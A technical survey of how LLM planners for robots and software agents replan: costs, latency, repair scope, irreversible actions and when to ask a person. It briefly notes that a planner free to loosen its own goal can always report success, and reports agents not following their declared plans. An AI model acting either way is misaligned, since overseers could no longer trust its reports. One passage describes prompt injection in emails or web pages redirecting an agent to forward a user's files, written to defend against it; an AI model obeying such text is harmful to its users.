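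The step-by-step agent used two to three times as many input tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for). The ratio reached 4.7, its highest, on a dataset where the prompt described 27 tools, because the agent sent the descriptions again with every call. Planning everything at once roughly halved output tokens for GPT-5-mini, which otherwise reasoned at length before every step, but increased them for the other three models.

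Longer and more branching questions were harder for both agents, usually by similar amounts. Both agents also lost accuracy when the researchers made the tools less forgiving, for instance by returning only the top search result. The step-by-step agent usually handled this no better than the other agent, even though it read every result.

Some step-by-step agents got stuck repeating the same action. Gemini 3 Flash repeated a lookup with identical wording in 46% of HotpotQA questions when it planned step by step, and in 6% when it wrote full plans. With only one search result, the figures rose to 67% and 14%. Otani and colleagues suggest that writing out the rest of the plan makes the model reconsider its strategy, whereas choosing only the next action makes it easy to try the same thing again. Yao and colleagues saw similar repetition of thoughts and actions in ReAct.

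These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues. Otani and colleagues let an agent retry up to eight times after failures, while the failure-only planner on the tabletop had a single replan. A failed lookup is also easy to detect because it returns nothing valid, whereas the tabletop planner's ordering mistakes produced no signal. In addition, a database does not change while the agent is reading it. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks like these, and say that planning one step at a time may still be better for exploration or in uncertain surroundings.

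Some tasks need exploration because a model can't plan around a menu it hasn't seen. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents planned a task on a website, explored the site, and then rewrote the plan. The new plans resembled human plans less than the first ones did, but the agents completed significantly more sub-goals with them.

Planning once also lets a person or a program review the whole plan before anything happens. A reviewer could notice that the plan has a cleaning robot using bleach on a wooden table, or a software agent deleting a folder. With step-by-step planning, the reviewer would have to approve each action as it came up, without seeing the later ones.

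The other advantage is security. A software agent reads web pages, emails and documents written by strangers, and some of these may contain prompt injections, which are text designed to redirect the agent, such as an instruction to forward the user's files. If the model wrote its plan before reading any of that text, the text can't add a step to the plan.

The protection is incomplete. If the plan is to send a file to whichever address appears in an email, an attacker can still change the address. A system that replans after a failure also passes what it has read to the planner, so an attacker who can cause a failure may be able to influence the new plan. Limiting the new plan to the kinds of steps the user has already approved would reduce this risk.

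### What each planner call costs

The number of tokens grows faster than the number of calls, because each call usually includes the history of the task so far. Suppose a task has 20 steps. The fixed part of the prompt (instructions, skills and examples) is 2,000 tokens, and each completed step adds 200 tokens of history.

If the system calls the planner before each of 20 steps, the first call contains 2,000 tokens, the second 2,200 and the last 5,800, for a total of 78,000. If it calls the planner every five steps, the four calls contain 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens, for a total of 14,000, compared with 2,000 if it plans only once.

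In general, let $P$ be the length of the fixed prompt, $H$ the history added per step, $h$ the control horizon and $n$ the number of calls, which is the number of steps divided by $h$. Then

$$\text{input tokens} = nP + Hh\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

The second term grows with the square of the task's length. If the same agent had 100 steps instead of 20 and replanned before each one, it would use 1.19 million input tokens, 15 times as many for a task five times as long.

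Replanning only on failure uses a number of tokens between these figures. If actions fail at steps 7 and 14, the system makes three calls totaling 10,200 tokens. Otani and colleagues measured much smaller savings than the 39-fold difference between 78,000 and 2,000, partly because their tasks were shorter and the full-plan agent sometimes had to replan.

Prompt caching reduces the difference. When a language model reads a prompt, it computes internal values for each token that depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, the provider can reuse the stored values instead of recomputing them, and it charges less for those tokens. The last column of the table gives the cost as an equivalent number of full-price tokens, assuming that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price.

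| Planner called | Calls | Input tokens | Full-price equivalent with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every step | 20 | 78,000 | 13,020 |
| Every two steps | 10 | 38,000 | 8,840 |
| Every five steps | 4 | 14,000 | 5,900 |
| Once | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Without caching, replanning before every step costs 39 times as much as planning once. Caching reduces this to 6.5 times, but replanning before every step still costs about twice as much as replanning every five steps.

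The saving from caching depends on the order of the prompt. If something changes near the beginning, the model has to process everything after it again, so a prompt that opens with the current list of objects gets almost no benefit. The fixed instructions should come first, then the history in order, and then the current scene. Replacing old history with a summary also prevents reuse of the text after it, although the shorter prompt may be worth it. Caches usually expire when unused for a while, so a robot whose skills take several minutes may lose its cache between calls. Caching doesn't reduce the cost of output tokens, which are usually more expensive than input tokens, and a planner that rewrites its whole remaining plan at each call produces many of them.

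### Calls that arrive too late

For a robot, the time spent replanning may matter more than the money. Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, measured how long replanning took as the history grew. In one simulated navigation benchmark, the agents succeeded in every task, but 85.5% of their replanning calls missed a 2.5-second deadline. The success rate did not reflect these delays, presumably because the benchmark did not penalise late answers. Such delays would matter for a robot walking among people.

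The BRACE system shortens the history before each call. A small network scores how useful each token is, and BRACE drops the least useful ones but always keeps the beginning of the prompt and the most recent part. This cut the share of late calls to 4.7% without lowering the success rate.

BRACE also decides whether to call the planner at all. Events such as a failed action or a possible collision raise a trigger $\tau_t$ at step $t$, but the system allows a call ($u_t = 1$) only if

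$$u_t = \mathbb{I}\left[\tau_t \wedge (\Delta_t \ge \delta) \wedge (\kappa_t \ge \omega)\right]$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the number of steps since the last call and $\kappa_t$ is the number since the plan last changed. The thresholds $\delta$ and $\omega$ set their respective minimums. $\delta$ prevents the system from calling the planner again right after a call, and $\omega$ gives a new plan time to work before another replaces it.

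These limits can do harm if the new plan is bad. Suppose $\omega$ is three and the first action of the new plan fails. The robot would have to keep following that plan for two more steps. BRACE therefore relaxes the limits after repeated failures.

In a harder task that required several robot arms to coordinate, agents failed both with a fixed plan and when they replanned without these controls. With BRACE and the shortened history, they succeeded in 80% of runs. Since the system changes both the timing and length of the calls, this result doesn't show which change mattered more.

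An agent can avoid most replanning calls by using a more selective trigger. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent replanned only when its partner's behaviour contradicted its prediction. In one setting, it replanned twice per episode and earned an average reward of 1,533. An agent that replanned every ten steps made 43 replanning calls per episode and earned 1,490. When a separate language model decided whether to replan, the agent replanned 119 times and earned 1,480. Frequent replanning brought no benefit in this setting because most of the calls came when nothing relevant had changed.

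### A slow planner above a fast controller

Robots can also avoid waiting for the planner by running it alongside the controller, which keeps the arm moving while the planner works on the next instruction. The planner can then replan often, even in the middle of a skill.

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) uses two vision-language models, an upper and a lower one, built on the same base of about three billion parameters. The upper model turns a request such as "make me a vegetarian sandwich" into short commands like "pick up one piece of lettuce", which the lower model carries out. The upper model runs on a one-second timer, and most commands describe one to three seconds of work, so it often runs again before the lower model has finished the last command.

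Shi and colleagues considered having the system detect when each command was complete, but found the simple timer worked well. A timer avoids the detector errors described earlier. If the robot hasn't finished picking up the lettuce, the upper model can issue the same command again. They didn't compare different intervals, so one second may not be the best choice.

The upper model receives the current camera images and the request, but no transcript of earlier steps. Its prompt therefore doesn't grow, and calling it every second remains practical. But it must plan from scratch on each call and infer from the images alone which steps are already done. Training on labelled robot recordings probably makes up for some of the missing history.

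A person who didn't know which system was running scored each method on 20 trials each of clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries. Hi Robot's commands matched the user's request and the scene over 40% more often on average than those of GPT-4o, a much larger model that Shi and colleagues had not trained on robot data. GPT-4o often lost track once the robot began to touch things, and once told it to "pick up bermuda triangle". When a human expert gave the commands, the lower model carried them out almost perfectly. The planner's choices therefore limited performance more than the robot's movements did, as with the larger planners in the Gemini Robotics 1.5 tests.

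Google's current systems have the same two levels. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. The reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, directs a separate action model. According to Hansen and Xu, the reasoning model can work out the next step while the robot carries out the current one, so the robot doesn't pause to plan. It can also identify when an event happens, such as a cup becoming full, to within about a second on average.

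Google DeepMind released a new action model, Gemini Robotics 2.5 (Parada, 2026), in November 2026. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that, in tests at two Mercedes-Benz plants, the reasoning model ran the workflow while the new model controlled a humanoid's arms and hands. The robot sorted metal brackets into containers with a 96% success rate. The trial shows that the two-level design works in a factory, but no comparison with a fixed plan was reported, and a fixed plan might do well at sorting brackets.

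If the planner takes three seconds to respond while the system keeps acting, its new instruction is based on the scene as it was three seconds earlier. If a mug falls during that time, the instruction may already be wrong. The controller or a fast monitor has to handle events that happen faster than the planner can respond.

### Choosing a horizon

*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that the right replanning interval is unlikely to be fixed, and recommends measuring reaction delay, wasted actions and computation used as well as success. A rough calculation still helps to find a starting value.

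If a detector reliably reports a problem, the system should replan at that point and doesn't need a timer. The timer is for problems that no detector reports. Let $c$ be the time a planner call takes, $w$ the time an action takes, and $\varepsilon$ the chance per action of an unreported problem that makes the following actions useless. Calling the planner every $h$ actions costs $c/h$ per action. A problem goes unnoticed for about $h/2$ actions on average, which costs $\varepsilon w h/2$ per action. The total is smallest when

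$$h^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\varepsilon w}}$$

Suppose a model call takes 6 seconds, an action takes 10 seconds, and an unreported problem occurs once in 20 actions. The best horizon is about five actions. If problems occur once in four actions, the best horizon is about two, and if they occur once in 500, it is about 24. In that last case, a robot doing a 20-step task should plan once and replan only on failure.

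The formula leaves out the harm a replan can do, and Llama's result with the cubes shows that replanning does harm with some models. This harm should be included in $c$. If one call in 20 spoils a good plan, and recovering takes two minutes, each call adds another 6 seconds on average, and the best horizon in the first example rises from five actions to seven. Engineers can estimate how often calls spoil plans by running the planner on scenes where the existing plan is still correct and counting how often it makes the plan worse. Warm-starting should lower that number. If the planner runs while the robot moves, $c$ no longer includes waiting time, so the horizon can be much shorter, as in Hi Robot.

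The formula also assumes that a late correction only wastes time. The system should check the scene again before any action the robot can't undo, such as pouring a drink or deleting a file, even if it has just called the planner.

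## Choosing how much of the plan to rewrite

A system that calls the planner again during a task also needs a rule for how much of the plan the planner may change. This table lists the repairs from narrowest to widest.

| Repair | What changes | When the mug task needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the skill | nothing | the mug slips back onto the counter |
| Insert a step | one or two steps before the one that failed | the robot's only hand is already holding a plate |
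| Rewrite the remaining plan | every step still to come | the mug falls into dirty water |
| Rewrite the control code | how a skill moves the arm | the gripper closes a centimetre too high every time |
| Change the goal | what counts as finished | the mug breaks |

A repair that is too narrow leaves the cause in place, so the failure comes back, while one that is too wide can spoil steps that were fine. Retrying is the simplest repair and suits near misses. The other four repairs need something new from the planner or a person.

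### Inserting the missing step: CAPE

A one-armed robot holding a plate can't pick up a mug, however often it tries, until it puts the plate down. *CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) gets the language model to add that step by telling it which precondition failed.

CAPE builds on the zero-shot planner, which translates each step the model proposes into a permitted action. Before the robot acts, ordinary code compares the action's preconditions with the current state. The action goes ahead unless a precondition fails, in which case the system writes a short prompt containing the task, the steps so far, the failed step and an error message, such as "I cannot pick up the mug because my hand is not free". The model continues the text with a corrective step, which goes through the same check. The model has no list of skills or preconditions, so it has to infer the remedy from the message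 and its earlier steps.

Raman and colleagues varied how much the error message revealed. The shortest version reported only that the task had failed, while the fullest gave the cause. Some prompts also included three examples of errors with their corrections. A resampling baseline gave the model no message and tried the model's next-best steps in order until one could run.

The tests covered 100 household tasks in seven VirtualHome scenes, and six tasks in two rooms with Spot, a four-legged robot with one arm. Five people judged whether each sampled plan would accomplish its task.

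| Method | VirtualHome: correct | VirtualHome: executable | Spot: correct | Spot: executable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot planner | 38.2% | 72.5% | 16.7% | 41.6% |
| Resampling | 38.9% | 76.4% | 13.3% | 75.0% |
| SayCan with perfect feasibility estimates | 28.9% | 100% | 28.3% | 83.3% |
| CAPE, failure only | 41.1% | 97.6% | 18.3% | 75.0% |
| CAPE, cause | 42.6% | 98.3% | 31.7% | 100% |
| CAPE, cause and examples | 47.0% | 98.6% | 45.0% | 100% |
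| CAPE, cause, examples and new scoring | 49.6% | 96.3% | 50.0% | 100% |

The last row also uses a new formula for matching the model's phrases to permitted actions, so the gain in that row doesn't come from the error messages.

In VirtualHome, telling the model why an action failed, rather than only that it failed, raised the share of correct plans by only 1.5 percentage points. On the Spot robot it raised the share by 13 points, and worked examples added another 13. Spot's tasks depended more on its physical constraints, such as having to stand up before walking and empty its hand before opening anything. But the Spot figures come from 12 plans per method, and the judges often disagreed.

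The resampling baseline shows why the error message matters. It resolved 202 errors and left 5,168 unresolved, because the next-best step usually violated the same precondition. The fullest prompt, without the new scoring, resolved 396 errors and left 225 unresolved.

SayCan scored low for a different reason. It chose only steps that could run, but the language model often gave too low a probability to the step that would have cleared the obstacle, such as putting down the plate. An error message makes that step a likely continuation.

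Although almost every plan could be executed, people rejected half of them. An inserted step lets a plan continue but doesn't correct one that was heading towards the wrong result. Raman and colleagues also assumed that the skills always work, so the experiment doesn't include failures such as a mug slipping.

### Rewriting the rest of the plan: AdaPlanner

AdaPlanner, by Sun and colleagues, lets the model rewrite the whole plan after a failure, then resumes execution partway through the new version. The plan is a Python function divided into sub-goals, each ending in an assertion. Unlike in ProgPrompt, a failed assertion prompts the model to revise the plan.

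The mug task might produce this program, which follows the pattern of an example about lettuce in *AdaPlanner*:

```python
def solution(agent, start_from=1):
    # 1: pick up the mug   2: wash it   3: put it in the cupboard
    if start_from <= 1:
        seen = agent.goto('countertop 2')
        mug = ask_LLM('Which mug is listed here? ' + seen)
        agent.take(mug, 'countertop 2')
        assert agent.holding == mug, report()
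    if start_from <= 2:
        agent.clean(mug, 'sinkbasin 1')
        assert agent.is_clean(mug), report()
    if start_from <= 3:
        agent.goto('cupboard 1')
        agent.put(mug, 'cupboard 1')
        assert agent.holding is None, report()
```

The first sub-goal goes as expected. The environment returns a sentence listing what is on the counter, and `ask_LLM` has the model pick out the name "mug 1", which the program stores for later. Sun and colleagues call this in-plan feedback, since it fills in a detail without changing the plan.

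The second sub-goal fails because the agent is still at the counter and can't wash anything there. The assertion calls `report()`, which returns the agent's location, the object it is holding, and its last three actions with the environment's responses. The system sends this report to the model in a prompt like the original one. The model writes a new function that moves the agent to the sink before washing.

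It then compares the old and new versions to choose `start_from`. The right value here is 2, because with 1 the agent would go back to the counter for a mug it is already holding, and with 3 it would put an unwashed mug in the cupboard. The system keeps the variables from the first run, so the second sub-goal can still use the stored name.

This worked well with the models available in 2023. The table shows success rates on 134 ALFWorld household games. Reflexion, one of the baselines, has the model write notes on a failed attempt and restart the game.

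| Method | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 61.9% | 47.8% |
| Reflexion | 88.1% (GPT-3 with GPT-3.5) | 53.0% |
| AdaPlanner | 91.8% | 80.6% |

AdaPlanner's lead over Reflexion in the first column is only five games. On games that required two objects, AdaPlanner succeeded in 47% and Reflexion in 94%.

Sun and colleagues also tested small computer tasks from MiniWoB++, such as filling in forms. Their strongest comparison is with RCI, an earlier method that keeps its original plan and corrects only the next action. AdaPlanner scored 91.1% to RCI's 81.6% on nine tasks where the page changes after an action, and 93.2% to 92.7% on 44 tasks where it doesn't. These results fit the expectation that a revisable plan helps only when there is something new to react to.

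Much of AdaPlanner's advantage came from writing plans as code. When Sun and colleagues translated the programs into ordinary English, success fell from 81% to 46% on ALFWorld and from 93% to 66% on MiniWoB++. In the 2026 retest, AdaPlanner still beat ReAct with GPT-5.6 but lost with a smaller model.

### Part of the plan or all of it?

AdaPlanner's model rewrites the full program to add one line. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) repairs only the sub-goal that failed. Its planner divides a household task into two to five sub-goals and records where each begins and ends. When a step fails, ordinary code works out the current state from the completed steps and identifies the sub-goal that failed. The model then rewrites the rest of that sub-goal in at most two calls and leaves the later sub-goals unchanged.

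Bui and colleagues injected failures partway through tasks in AI2-THOR, another simulated household. SAGE, which repairs only part of the plan, used 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer model calls than planners that rewrote all of it. Every method recovered every time, so the test can't show whether narrow repair is better or worse at recovering.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) found the opposite for plans with naturally occurring faults. It used 51 faulty plans written by GPT-3.5, and GPT-5.4 simulated a user giving feedback. Comments on the whole plan led to better repairs than comments on a selected part. The selective method had to locate the fault before fixing it, so it could fail at either step, and the faults often ran through the whole plan.

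The two results are compatible because an injected failure interrupts a sound plan, whereas the GPT-3.5 plans were wrong from the start. It makes sense to rewrite more of the plan when the plan itself was mistaken than when something outside it caused the failure.

It isn't always obvious how much of the plan to rewrite, because a failure may appear at a different step from the one that needs repair (*Plan-and-Patch*, 2026). A robot may notice at the cupboard that the mug is dirty, but the plan should have included washing it several steps earlier. If a narrow repair fails once, the next one should probably cover more of the plan.

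### Rewriting the control code

The repairs so far don't change the skills themselves. If the gripper always closes a centimetre too high, reordering the steps won't help, and someone has to change the code that moves it. Coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise programs, can now make that change themselves.

*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026) uses the language model only between attempts. During an attempt, a Python controller reads the camera and moves a simulated arm. When the attempt ends, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code receives a log, selected images and the controller's source code. It is prompted to identify the main failure, decide whether the cause lies in the vision, the logic or the settings, and choose the most useful change. It then writes a new controller for the next attempt.

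The agent learned two tasks quickly. When lifting a cube, it found that its depth estimates were 2.5 cm off, and then that the gripper was pressing down as it closed. The robot lifted the cube after three calls, and again in all four repeat runs. When moving a drinks can, the agent had been searching for something silver, but the can appeared red in the camera image. After two calls, it succeeded in all 20 repeats.

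Stacking one cube on another was harder. The agent tried seven versions of the movement code, and none succeeded. The fault was in the vision code, where a sign error and a mismatched camera convention made the estimated cube positions wrong by 5 to 8 cm. After the agent rewrote the vision code, the success rate rose, reaching 91% with the last of about 20 versions. In the remaining failures, the gripper knocked the lower cube. The agent correctly identified this cause but never found a way to avoid it.

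The seven failed versions show that rewriting much of the plan can still fail if it changes the wrong thing. Rewriting only between attempts also requires a fresh scene each time. That works for a robot practising in a simulator, but a robot that has spilled a drink in someone's kitchen can't undo the spill before trying again.

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu et al., 2026) tested rewriting during the attempt. The agent writes a program, the robot runs it to the end, and the agent sees the result and writes another, whereas VLCP rewrites on a fixed schedule. The scene never resets, so each program has to start from the state the last one left. *EmbodiedEvo* (2026) notes that editing the code does not undo what the robot has already done.

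The tests covered seven tasks and 12 models. Giving the models printed output and error messages between programs improved results for most of them. Adding raw camera images then made results worse. Results were best when a separate vision-language model described in words what had changed in the scene and whether the task was complete. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may use images better.

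Fu and colleagues used these findings to build CaP-Agent0. It uses the written descriptions and a library of nine helper functions that earlier agents had written. At each turn, one model merges several draft programs into a final version. Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRUA*, later gave Claude Code much less help. It had a terminal on the robot's computer, some documentation and a few basic tools, and it decided when to look, what to write and how to check its work. The table gives success rates in simulation. Robotics researchers wrote and debugged the human programs beforehand.

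| Task | Human program | CaP-Agent0 | OpenRUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Stack two cubes | 73% | 98% | 100% |
| Wipe up a spill | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insert a peg | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Restack cubes | 47% | 89% | 100% |
| Lift with two arms | 94% | 74% | 99% |
| Hand over between arms | 91% | 20% | 94% |
| **Average** | 82.6% | 68.3% | 99.0% |

The human programs ran once, without revision, so the agents did better on restacking partly because they had extra turns. OpenRUA's improvement over CaP-Agent0 also can't be credited to its simpler set-up, because OpenRUA used a newer model, Claude Opus 5. But within a year these seven tasks went from unsolved to almost solved. Longer kitchen tasks remain hard. OpenRUA succeeded in 28.1% of those that combined several skills in ways absent from the training data of competing systems.

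An agent that rewrites code after a failure needs to know why the failure happened. In *Fly-by-Code* (2026), which controls simulated flying robots that handle objects, the agent first writes a small diagnostic program. The program may move the camera to a better viewpoint or push an object to find out whether it is stuck. The success rate on six tasks was 75% with this step, compared with 48.3% when the agent received only a record of the run and 31.7% when it received only the terminal output.

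The new code may also be worse than the old. Kumar's system returns to the previous controller if the new one won't load, but a controller that loads and performs badly stays in use. The agent in *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) keeps a revision only if it passes validation.

### Changing the goal

If the mug breaks, no plan can put it in the cupboard. The planner could fetch another clean mug, or sweep up and stop. Either would change what the person asked for, and a planner that is allowed to loosen its own goal can always report success. It is safer for the planner to propose a new goal and for a person to approve it.

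More often the person changes the goal, for example by asking for tea when the robot has been working towards serving coffee. *Revisable by Design* (2026) analyses what happens when a new requirement arrives partway through a task and conflicts with work the agent has already done. How hard it is to adapt depends on the kind of action the agent has already taken.

| What the agent has done | Example | Cost of the change |
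|---|---|---|
| Only looked | found the cups | none |
| Something with an exact inverse | opened a cupboard | small |
| Something it can only make up for | ground the beans | unavoidable |
| Something permanent | poured the last of the milk into the coffee | the effect stays |

A better planner can't lower the last two costs once the robot has acted. If a share $\rho$ of a task's actions can be reversed with little or no effort, a run of $n$ actions contains on average at least $(1-\rho)n$ that are harder or impossible to reverse. With $\rho = 0.9$ and 20 actions, that is an average of at least two.

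### A worse-looking plan that works better

A revised plan can look worse than the original and still work better. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* tested agents on 104 tasks on live websites, with GPT-5-nano as the main model. After an agent failed, the model received the history, decided whether to continue from the last successful step or start over, and wrote a new plan. Each agent could replan once.

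Replanning raised overall success and the share of sub-goals completed, even though the new plans were less like human ones. In plans written as ordinary text, the share of human steps with an exact counterpart fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. In plans written in PDDL, a formal planning language, it fell from 67.7% to 59.0%, and the share of human steps missing altogether rose from 2.2% to 14.5%.

This is probably due in part to what the model learned by exploring. Some of the missing steps may be due to the instructions, which told the model to list only the remaining work if it chose to continue. If so, the comparison counts finished steps as omissions. However, the text plans show no such rise under the same instructions.

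The study compared agents with and without replanning but didn't test a second attempt at the old plan, so some of the gain may come simply from having another try. Replanning could also help only so much, since agents given a human plan still completed only 36.4% of tasks, mostly because they clicked the wrong things.

### Plans that agents declare and don't follow

All of this assumes that the agent carries out its new plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* The system put a model-written plan in the prompt of an ordinary ReAct agent. A rule-based program then matched the agent's actions to the plan and counted the plan as followed if every step that the rules could score appeared in order, even if the agent took other actions in between. Each figure below is an average over three runs.

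| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household games | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web, website tasks | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena, website tasks | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of those with eight to ten.

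These rates are rough. Two human annotators did not agree very often on 100 ALFWorld runs, and the program agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. Leaving a plan also isn't always a mistake, because an agent should skip a step that has become unnecessary.

So the better question is whether making the agent follow its plan helps. Oota and colleagues also built executors that give the agent one part of the plan at a time, so it can't depart from the plan. The table shows ALFWorld success rates.

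| Execution | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in the prompt only | 48.0% | 54.0% | 15.3% |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 55.6% | 55.0% | 51.5% |
| Enforced, remaining plan revised after each step | 63.3% | 66.2% | 55.0% |

Enforcing the plan greatly improved the weakest model's results but helped Qwen little. Allowing revisions then added between 3 and 11 points. On SWE-bench, however, two of the three models did worse with revisions than with a fixed plan, so the benefit of revising depends on the task.

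If the plan is only text in a prompt, a good revision may not change what the agent does. Systems such as AdaPlanner avoid most of this problem because a Python interpreter runs the plan line by line.

### Signs of a bad revision

Three kinds of damage are easy to look for, and a short program can catch most of them before the robot moves.

A planner that starts again from scratch may undo finished work. For example, it might take the mug back out of the cupboard to "find" it. *SDA-PLANNER* (2025) describes rewriting the whole plan as generally inefficient and notes that the agent can't reverse some of its earlier actions. The system should record which goal conditions already hold and flag any new step that would break one.

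The agent may repeat the action that just failed. In the web study, 10.4% of GPT-5-nano's failures involved taking the same action more than three times, and 34.2% of all its actions left the page unchanged. In one run, it tried three times to choose a theme park from a menu and got the same error each time. A program can compare the first step of the new plan with the step that failed and reject an exact repeat if nothing in the scene has changed. It should still allow a retry after a slip that moved the mug.

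Replanning can also lose a rule the person gave. If the instruction was to use the clean mug and the replanning prompt mentions only "the mug", the new plan may use whichever mug is closer. Warm-starting helps because the old plan reflects some of the rules, but it is safer to store the person's constraints separately and add them to every prompt word for word.

### Actions the robot can't take back

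Revising the plan after a permanent action is too late, so the check has to happen before the action. This check can take little compute. SAGE uses about 250 lines of ordinary code to track the state through the plan and block any step whose preconditions don't hold. The check takes 0.008 milliseconds per plan, and it raised the share of steps that the simulator accepted by up to 11 percentage points. It can only enforce rules that somebody has written down or that the system has learned, so it would stop the robot from placing a mug in a closed cupboard but not from pouring coffee into a cracked mug.

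A second approach classifies actions by whether the agent can reverse them. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that each software tool carry a declaration of whether its actions can be reversed, so that the system can determine how much care a call needs before making it. *POLAR* (2026) works out the steps that would restore the earlier state, and a reviewer can inspect them before approving the action. If no such steps exist, the action deserves a stricter check.

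*ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026) checks every physical action. The planner can request only one action that changes the world before it has to wait for a fresh observation. Separate software that the planner can't modify blocks the request if the planner hasn't confirmed the target or if required evidence is missing. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner, the system solved 92 of 130 simulated tasks on the first try and 117 within five tries. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this takes more planner calls and more time than letting an agent run a whole program. A system could reserve the full procedure for actions that can't be exactly undone.

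*Revisable by Design* recommends postponing irreversible steps where possible. A software agent can write all its emails as drafts and send them at the end, and it can move files to a recycling folder instead of deleting them. A robot making coffee can find the cup, check that it is clean and confirm the order before it pours.

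## Deciding when to ask a person

A robot can avoid mistakes by checking an order before it pours the coffee, but if it checks every detail with the person, it saves them no work. The first consideration is whether the robot could find the answer without asking.

### Doubts that looking can settle

Suppose a person tells a robot to put the clean mug in the cupboard. If there is no mug on the counter, the robot can turn its camera to check whether it is in the sink. If there are two clean mugs on the counter, the robot has to ask which one the person meant, because the camera can't show that.

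| Doubt | Where the answer is | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Is the mug in the sink? | in the kitchen | look |
| Did the mug slip because the grip was weak? | in the force sensor's record | read it |
| Should the mug go in upright? | in common knowledge | carry on |
| Which mug does this person usually use? | in earlier requests | check them |
| Which of two clean mugs did you mean? | with the person | ask |

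In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,000 ambiguous kitchen instructions in a similar way. They expect a robot to ask whether someone wants the glass or the ceramic mug, but to work out without asking that bread goes in the toaster. Only 42% of their instructions depend on a person's preference and therefore call for a question.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, compared looking again with asking a person, using a real robot arm with a camera near its gripper. At each step of their method, a vision-language model chose whether to take another view, ask the person or select an object. Two rival methods could ask but not move the camera, and a fourth method picked an object from the first view. Each method had one trial in each of nine scenes.

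| Method | Right object, out of 9 | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Picks from the first view | 2 | 0 |
| Asks yes or no about one object at a time | 7 | 9 |
| Asks the person to choose between objects in view | 7 | 8 |
| Looks first, asks if still unsure | 9 | 3 |

In five scenes, the rival methods found the right object only by having the person look for it. In the last two, they could not find the requested medicine because it was out of view. In one of these, both methods asked only about the visible boxes, which did not include the right one, and the person's answers led them to the wrong box.

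Liu and Yang ran only nine trials per method and chose scenes in which looking would matter. Looking also takes time. The robot needed 16 new views to find the volume marking on a book, when asking a person one question would have been enough.

Other sensors can also make a question unnecessary. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated grasps that failed because of a weak grip, a heavy object or a slippery surface. A classifier using the robot's force data identified the cause 99% of the time, but no classifier using camera images got above 55%. Four of six vision-language models also did better when given the force data as ten lines of text. A robot should check its force data before asking a person why a grasp failed.

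### KnowNo: ask if more than one option remains

When the doubt is about what the person wants, the planner needs a rule for how much uncertainty should make it ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known such rule, KnowNo.

The planner first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here". The system then gives the list to the model as a multiple-choice question and records the probability the model assigns to each letter. It scores letters rather than whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

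These probabilities aren't reliable on their own, since a model may give 0.9 to a wrong answer. KnowNo therefore sets its threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's scores to produce a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. This method needs a calibration set of example tasks for which a person has marked the correct option.

For each calibration example $i$, let $\hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$ be the score the model gave the correct option $y_i$ in situation $x_i$. The system computes

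$$\kappa_i = 1 - \hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$$

which is large when the model gave the correct option a low score. With $N$ examples and a tolerated error rate $\epsilon$, the system sorts these values and takes

$$\hat q = \text{the } \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil\text{-th smallest } \kappa_i$$

In a new situation $x$ it keeps every option whose score is high enough:

$$C(x) = \{\, y : \hat f(x)_y \ge 1 - \hat q \,\}$$

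If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

With 19 calibration examples and a tolerated error of 20%, $(19+1) \times 0.8 = 16$, so $\hat q$ is the 16th smallest value. If that value is 0.7, the system keeps options that score at least 0.3. When the planner scores two clean mugs 0.5 and 0.4, the system keeps both and the robot asks which one to pick up. When the scores are 0.85 and 0.10, the system keeps only the first mug and the robot picks it up.

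Lowering the tolerated error makes the robot ask more often. At 5%, the rule takes the 19th smallest value, which is the largest. If that value is 0.92, the threshold drops to 0.08, so the mug at 0.10 now stays in the set and the robot asks in the second case too.

### What the guarantee covers

If the new task comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its $\kappa$ is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 values. It therefore has a 16 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 16, and in those cases the correct option passes the threshold. This holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate. A poor model gets a lower threshold, so more options pass and the system asks a person more often.

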